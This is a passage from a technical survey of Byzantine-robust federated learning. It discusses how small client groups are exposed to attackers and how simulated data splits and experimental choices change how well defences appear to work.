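Attackers who form their own cluster do little harm, because honest clients don't use their model. They do more damage by joining an honest cluster, and all f of them can choose the same one. If that cluster has M honest members, its Byzantine fraction can reach f/(M + f). Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee requires this fraction to be below one half in every cluster, so every cluster needs more than f honest members.

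Suppose there are 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and the honest clients form groups of 60, 25 and 5. If all ten attackers join the same group, they make up 14% of the largest group, 29% of the middle one or 67% of the smallest. An attack that the whole system could easily tolerate can therefore take over the smallest group's model.

The conditions in the proof by Werner and colleagues also become stricter for small groups. Ignoring constants, if a group contains a fraction q of all clients, its distance from the other groups must be at least σ/q, and δ can be at most q. For a group with half the clients, the required distance is 2σ. For a group of two children's hospitals among 100 clients, it is 50σ, and the proof covers at most about two attackers.

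An attacker does the most damage from just inside the radius. If three attackers send 7 to one of the two children's hospitals, its estimate becomes (5 + 5 + 7 + 7 + 7)/5 = 6.2 instead of 5. Suppose each hospital's gradient has a noise variance of 1. Without attackers, pooling the two gradients would halve the expected squared error to 0.5. With the attackers, the error rises to about 1.5, so the hospital would have done better alone. The radius still limits the harm, since an attacker who sent 1,000 would have no effect.

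The published attack tests are easier than this. Werner and colleagues added 50 Byzantine clients to each of four groups of 50 honest ones, and their method still reached high accuracy. But the attackers sent either very large gradients or gradients with reversed signs, and neither attack is designed to land at the edge of the radius. Ghosh and colleagues tested their method on search-engine data with 30% of clients Byzantine, where its error was about half that of a method with no robust steps. They had first removed small groups from the dataset, leaving four large clusters.

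Finding one's own group also requires more communication and reduces privacy. With 300 clients, the method by Werner and colleagues requires about 90,000 exchanges per round, and clients see one another's models and gradients. A variant in which the server clusters the clients' momentum needs only about 300 exchanges but assumes that members of a group have identically distributed momentum.

### Keeping several models when most clients are Byzantine

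In the example of the four people choosing a meeting place, no single answer was safe, but a list containing both kilometre 0 and kilometre 10 would include the right one. List-decodable learning uses this idea, returning several answers and guaranteeing that at least one is good.

Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, apply it to federated learning. The server keeps a list of q models, and each round works as follows:

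1. The server picks a model from the list at random and sends it to a randomly chosen client, which trains it further.
2. The server adds the result to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
3. Every client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its own validation data.
4. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

The list must have at least 1/(1 − δ) models, rounded down. Suppose seven of ten clients are Byzantine, so q = 3 and each vote is among four models. If the three honest clients agree on the best model, it gets three votes. To eliminate it, the attackers would have to give each of the other three models at least three votes, which takes nine votes, but they have only seven.

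Progress is slow because a useful round must start with the best model and an honest client. The probability of this is 1/3 × 3/10, or one in ten, in this example. The bound on the remaining error is also proportional to q/(1 − δ), which is ten here and one when all clients are honest.

The convergence proof assumes that all honest clients have identically distributed data and therefore tend to vote for the same model. If one of the three honest clients is a children's hospital, it may be the only one to vote for the model that suits it. The other two vote for a second model, and the attackers can give three votes to a third and four to a fourth. The server then drops the children's model, so a rare group can still lose its model even though Liu and colleagues' method solves the problem of a Byzantine majority.

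### Who has enough data to choose?

Someone still has to choose λ, the collaboration level, the clustering radius or a model from the list. A client has one advantage over the server in making this choice, because its own data are a trusted sample of the distribution it cares about. Kritharakis and colleagues mention a similar arrangement, in which a trusted client temporarily takes over the server's role.

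But the clients that most need help from others have the least data to make this choice. If the hospital with 30 training patients set aside 10 to compare models, it would have only 20 left to train on. For a model with 80% accuracy, an accuracy estimate from 10 patients has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which would hide most of the differences between the methods above.

Li and colleagues faced the same problem with Ditto. Clients with at least four validation examples chose λ from three values, while those with fewer used a fixed λ, 0.1 under a strong attack and 1 otherwise. This rule requires clients to know whether the attack is strong, which a real client with so few examples would have to guess.

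## How far do simulated data splits shape the results?

Most of the comparisons in the previous sections come from simulations. Researchers divide a public dataset, usually of small images, among simulated clients, often only 10 to 60 of them. How they divide it affects how well each defence appears to work, and sometimes which one appears best. A hospital with 30 patients can't test defences on its own data, so it has to rely on published comparisons like these.

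### How researchers divide a dataset

The simplest method is to sort the training examples by class. Shi and colleagues then cut the sorted list into equal pieces, one for each honest client. With ten equally common classes and eight honest clients, every client gets examples from two classes. Other researchers limit each client to one or two classes directly.

A gentler method puts clients into groups, one per class. Each group takes a share b of its data from its own class and the rest from other classes, and clients in the same group have identically distributed data. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues call this split FCJ in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (2023).

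The Dirichlet split has two versions. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* draws a random mix of classes for each client. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for attacks and defences, instead randomly divides each class's images among the clients. This also makes the clients' datasets unequal in size. With 20 clients, ten equally common classes and α = 0.1, the standard deviation of a client's dataset size is about 80% of the average size, compared with 10% at α = 10. Two papers can therefore both report α = 0.1 when only one has clients with very different amounts of data.

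The next table shows how α affects one client's mix of ten classes in the first version. Each class's share averages 10%, with variance 0.09/(10α + 1).

| α | Standard deviation of a class's share | Average share of the client's largest class | Average number of classes below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 points | 67% | 6.2 |
| 1 | 9 points | 29% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3 points | 15% | almost 0 |

At α = 0.1, a typical client has one dominant class and almost no examples of six others. At α = 1, every possible mix of classes is equally likely. At α = 10, all clients have all ten classes in fairly similar amounts.

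### Why α does not determine G or B

The number α describes labels, whereas G and B describe gradients. Suppose that the images of each class come from the same distribution at every client, and that clients have enough data to make sampling noise negligible. A client's gradient is then the average of the ten class gradients, weighted by the client's class shares. If the classes are equally common overall, the expected variance of the clients' gradients around the overall average is

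V(θ)/(10α + 1),

where V(θ) is the variance of the ten class gradients at the current model θ. The divisor is 2 for α = 0.1, 11 for α = 1 and 101 for α = 10. But V depends on the model and changes during training.

A typical ten-class classifier has ten parameters that each add a fixed amount to one class's score. For an image of class c, the gradient for these parameters is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 in position c and 0 elsewhere. If the untrained model gives every class a probability of 10%, then for these parameters alone V is 0.9, and the variance between clients is 0.45 at α = 0.1 and 0.009 at α = 10. Once the model gives the right class 99% and divides the rest equally among the others, V is only 0.00011. The variance at α = 0.1 is then about 0.00006, less than a hundredth of the variance at α = 10 when training began.

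G² must bound the variance at every θ, while B² depends on how the variance compares with the squared average gradient. Both can change with the architecture even if the data split stays the same. In the earlier experiment, for example, wider networks had a lower measured B². *Bant* (2025) notes that two constants in its analysis grow steadily as α falls, but this gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

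In a simulation, researchers can estimate G and B because they know which clients are honest. They can save the model at several stages of training, compute each honest client's full gradient, and plot the variance of these gradients against the squared length of their average. A straight line on or above all the points has intercept G² and slope B². Suppose the squared length falls from 16 to 4 and then 1, while the variance falls from 20 to 8 and then 5. The line with G² = 4 and B² = 1 passes through all three points, whereas with B = 0, G² would have to be 20.

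The estimate covers only the saved models, so the true constants may be larger. Small batches, however, inflate the estimate by adding sampling noise to the variance. Estimation is harder for a real server, which would have to know which gradients to leave out. Attackers can increase the apparent variance, or reduce it by sending values near the average.

### What label splits leave out

Differences in class proportions are only one kind of heterogeneity. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, October 2026) also lists differences in features, in the relation between features and labels, in the amount of data, and across places and times. Two hospitals may have equal shares of healthy and sick patients but use different X-ray machines, or disagree about which faint shadows count as disease. A keyboard user may change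 jobs and start writing about different things.

These omissions can favour a defence. Dividing a dataset by label leaves every image and its label unchanged, so a network large enough to fit the original dataset also fits every simulated client. The clients then share an optimum, as some guarantees require, whereas real hospitals with conflicting diagnoses would not. Label splits also match BOBA's assumption that images of the same class look alike across clients. Experiments with a split that stays fixed during training can't test whether a defence mistakes a change in an honest client's data for the start of an attack.

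In other respects, a simulated split can be too severe. *Giskard* (2026), which tests a median designed for encrypted computation, includes very small values of α to find where median-based rules fail, "not as representative deployment assumptions". A rule that fails when nearly all of each client's data belong to one class may still suit hospitals that all see a similar range of patients.

### Data that arrive already divided

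Some datasets record who produced each example, so researchers can split the data by its real source. LEAF is a collection of such datasets, including FEMNIST, which has one client per writer. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes FEMNIST as having 3,400 clients, 62 classes and 671,585 images, or about 200 images per writer. The paper also uses posts by 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow. FLamby contains seven medical datasets, each divided among two to six real institutions.

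Researchers still make choices when they use natural data. For FEMNIST, *ProDiGy* includes only writers with at least 350 images, above the average of 200. This leaves out clients with little data, whose updates are noisier. FEMNIST writers also differ mainly in handwriting style, so the dataset doesn't represent hospitals that see different diseases.

Naturally divided data aren't always harder to defend. The Blades tests include recordings of six activities, such as walking and sitting, from smartphones worn by 30 volunteers. Most defences kept higher accuracy on these recordings than on artificially divided CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues suggest that the activity task is simpler, so honest updates vary less.

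With real institutions, the number of clients can matter as much as the differences between them. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so it can't protect four hospitals against one attacker. Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, needs seven clients to tolerate one attacker. With four hospitals and one attacker, the trimmed mean averages the middle two values, which is the same as taking the median. Of the 84,344 configurations in Malkani's hospital study, 30,130 were invalid because they had too few clients for the rule.

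Attacks can also stop working in small groups. With four or six hospitals and one attacker, ALIE's usual formula gives z = 0, so the attacker sends the exact average and does no deliberate harm. Even a poor defence would pass this test. Malkani therefore excluded these runs from the average over attacks and added a version of the attack with z = 1.

### The settings behind the main comparisons

The tests in earlier sections cover a limited range of clients, datasets and splits:

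| Test | Clients | Byzantine share | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karimireddy and colleagues, mimic attack | 25 | 20% | MNIST sorted by digit |
| Allouah and colleagues, NNM | 17 | 24% | MNIST, α = 0.1 |
| Allouah and colleagues, NNM | 17 | 12% | CIFAR-10, α = 1 and 10 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues, STRIKE | 50 | 20% | CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, trimmed mean | 16 | 0% or 25% | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1, 1 and 10 |
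| *ProDiGy* | 10 to 100 | 10% to 30% | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1; FEMNIST |

The NNM study used its most lopsided split, α = 0.1, only on MNIST, the easier dataset. On CIFAR-10, it used no α below 1, and at α = 1 the variance of the class shares is less than a fifth of that at α = 0.1. The share of attackers was also half that on MNIST. The results therefore don't show whether NNM would keep its lead on CIFAR-10 with very lopsided data and 24% attackers. Allouah and colleagues later used NNM on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.2 and 0.075, but with only one attacker among 17 clients.

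These settings are harder than many others in the field. In their 2023 review of 50 papers on defences, Khan and colleagues found that about half used identically distributed data and only 22% used natural divisions of data between clients. About 30% drew most of their conclusions from MNIST, and almost 40% tested only simple attacks such as random noise or label flipping.

### How the set-up changes the conclusion

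The trimmed mean's results varied by dataset when Khan and colleagues tested it with 20% malicious clients. Their attack pushes every parameter against the honest clients' average. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST, and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. Researchers who used only MNIST could conclude that the trimmed mean almost stops the attack. The datasets also differ in number of classes and in how clients' data vary, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a natural division.

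A comparison on a single dataset gives clearer evidence that how the data are split matters. In their 2025 paper, Khan and colleagues split Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, in two ways and used the trimmed mean as the defense.

| Split | No attack | Same attack as above |
|---|---|---|
| FCJ, b = 0.1 | 89% | 84% |
| FCJ, b = 0.9 | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 86% | 59% |

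The two splits in which clients differ most, FCJ with b = 0.9 and Dirichlet with α = 0.1, give nearly the same accuracy without an attack but are 16 points apart under attack. With 100 clients in ten groups, each FCJ client has nine others with the same mix of data, while Dirichlet clients all have different mixes. Honest updates are therefore more scattered under the Dirichlet split, so a false update can deviate further without standing out. Khan and colleagues consider the Dirichlet split more realistic because its clients vary widely in size and number of classes, as they do in natural datasets. But they compare only labels and sizes, which doesn't show that a Dirichlet split reproduces other differences, such as handwriting style.

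The number of local steps can change which attacks do the most damage. In the Blades tests with 60 clients, sign flipping did little damage on Fashion-MNIST when clients sent one gradient per round, even with 30% attackers. When clients took 20 local steps, 15% attackers were enough to disrupt four of the six defences, and DnC failed with only 5%. ALIE and Min-Max caused serious damage with single gradients but much less with local steps. Li and colleagues point out that the original tests of DnC used single gradients and so did not reveal its weakness.

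Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the trimmed mean was more robust when clients took local steps than when they sent single gradients, because faster training left the attacker less time. The two findings are compatible, since they come from different attacks and defences, but results from testing one way of training may not hold for the other.

Rankings of defences also change between artificial and natural divisions, as DnC's did between CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST in the STRIKE experiments. Detection rates can change too. When Khan and colleagues slightly perturbed the clients' data, FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates don't match predictions from their past, found every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST. In both cases the images changed along with the division. A cleaner test would pool FEMNIST's images and redivide them by label, giving each client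 as many images as it had originally, so that only the division differed.

A robust rule can be unnecessary when the number of attackers is realistic. On Stack Overflow, the same attack had no effect on the plain average when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. The usual 20% would require an attacker to control about 60,000 users. One client can still ruin the plain average with a large enough vector, but the result shows how much a ranking can depend on the assumed attack.

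### Comparing results at different values of α

Results from different papers are hard to combine even when they concern the same rule. Dang and colleagues collect two sets of results for centered clipping on CIFAR-10 with local training. In the first, 25% of clients were malicious:

| Attack | Identically distributed data | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| IPM, ε = 0.5 | 77.8% | 57.0% |
| Label flipping | 69.8% | 52.4% |
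| ALIE | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Sign flipping | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| IPM, ε = 100 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Heterogeneous data lowered accuracy by 17 to 21 points under the first three attacks. The last two attacks defeated the rule completely even when all clients had the same kind of data, so heterogeneity can't explain those failures.

The second set used α = 0.5 and various numbers of attackers. Under IPM, the error rate was about 60% (40% accuracy), whether there were 3 attackers or 18. Together, the two sets don't show that centered clipping works better at α = 0.1, where it had 57% accuracy, than at α = 0.5. Dang and colleagues warn against such comparisons because the studies also differ in their attack settings and measures.

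Separating the effect of an attack from the difficulty of training on uneven data requires a baseline without an attack. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* provides one for its defence, which uses trusted data. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 91.0% with identically distributed data to 84.2% at α = 0.2. With 70% of clients using IPM, it fell from 82.7% to 66.9%. The attack thus lowered accuracy by 8 points with identically distributed data and by 17 points at α = 0.2. About 7 points of the 16-point fall under attack would have occurred without it.

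When only a new defence is tested at several values of α, its ranking against other defences remains uncertain. *FedIDM* (Yang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that checks updates against a small synthetic dataset built from clients' contributions. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, its error rate was about 14%, compared with 88% to 90% for MultiKrum. Its performance declined as α fell from 0.5 to 0.1, but that test didn't include the other defences. In the main comparison, half of the participating clients were malicious in half of the rounds. MultiKrum has no guarantee in such rounds even with identical data, so its failure is weak evidence about heterogeneity.

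In experiments cited in a survey by Dang and colleagues, Zawad and colleagues found that some backdoors became less effective as clients' data became more heterogeneous. The survey limits this finding to the configurations tested. Heterogeneity also made honest and malicious updates overfit in similar ways, which weakened defences that look for overfitting. Reported backdoor results need particular caution because *BackFed*, a benchmark for these attacks, found errors in the official code of several attacks that exaggerated their success.

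### What would a convincing experiment report?

A convincing experiment would test every defence on several divisions of the data, including a natural one. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* does this with several partitioning methods and recalibrated attacks. Reports should specify the version of the Dirichlet split, the dataset sizes and the random seeds. A single random split can be unrepresentative. With α = 0.1 and 13 honest clients, on average about one class in ten makes up more than 5% of a client's data at only one client or none. A different seed changes which class that is, and may change which defence protects it.

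The main result should be each defence's accuracy under the most damaging attack, tuned against that defence. Fixed attacks are too easy a test. In the Blades tests, the defence SignGuard stopped the ALIE and Min-Max attacks by checking how many parameters had positive and negative signs. When Li and colleagues altered the attacks to keep those proportions normal, SignGuard became vulnerable.

Each result also needs a baseline without an attack, with the defence still switched on. When the attacker takes over a client that would otherwise have supplied useful data, a second baseline should leave that client out. Malkani found that when the largest hospital in a skin-image experiment became malicious, the attack itself lowered accuracy by only 2.3 to 3.8 points under rules that count every hospital equally. Most of the total fall in accuracy came from losing that hospital's honest data, but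 a comparison with only the attack-free model would have made all of it look like the effect of the attack.

Studies should report accuracy for each client and class as well as overall. Only two of the 50 papers in the 2025 review by Khan and colleagues evaluated clients separately. Overall accuracy can mislead when some classes are much larger than others. When Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, overall accuracy under attack rose from 43% to 48% because the one full-size class dominated the score, but the average accuracy per class was only 27%. Results for small clients also need error margins. The Swiss hospital in the heart-disease data has 16 test patients, so an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 12 points.

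Researchers should fix their tuning rules before they see the test results. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* tunes the learning rate without attackers, which avoids choosing one that works only against a known attack. Malkani used validation data to set the learning rate and number of rounds in advance, and reported the average of the last three evaluations instead of the best one. The number of rounds matters because FLamby's defaults, 15 for the heart data and 9 for the skin images, end training before plain averaging has converged. A defence that merely trains faster could then look more robust.

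Shared software makes such tests easier to repeat. *SoK* provides an open benchmark with more than 32 attacks and defences, and *ByzFL* (2025) lets researchers specify a set of experiments in one configuration file. Researchers still have to choose data that resemble those in the system they want to protect.
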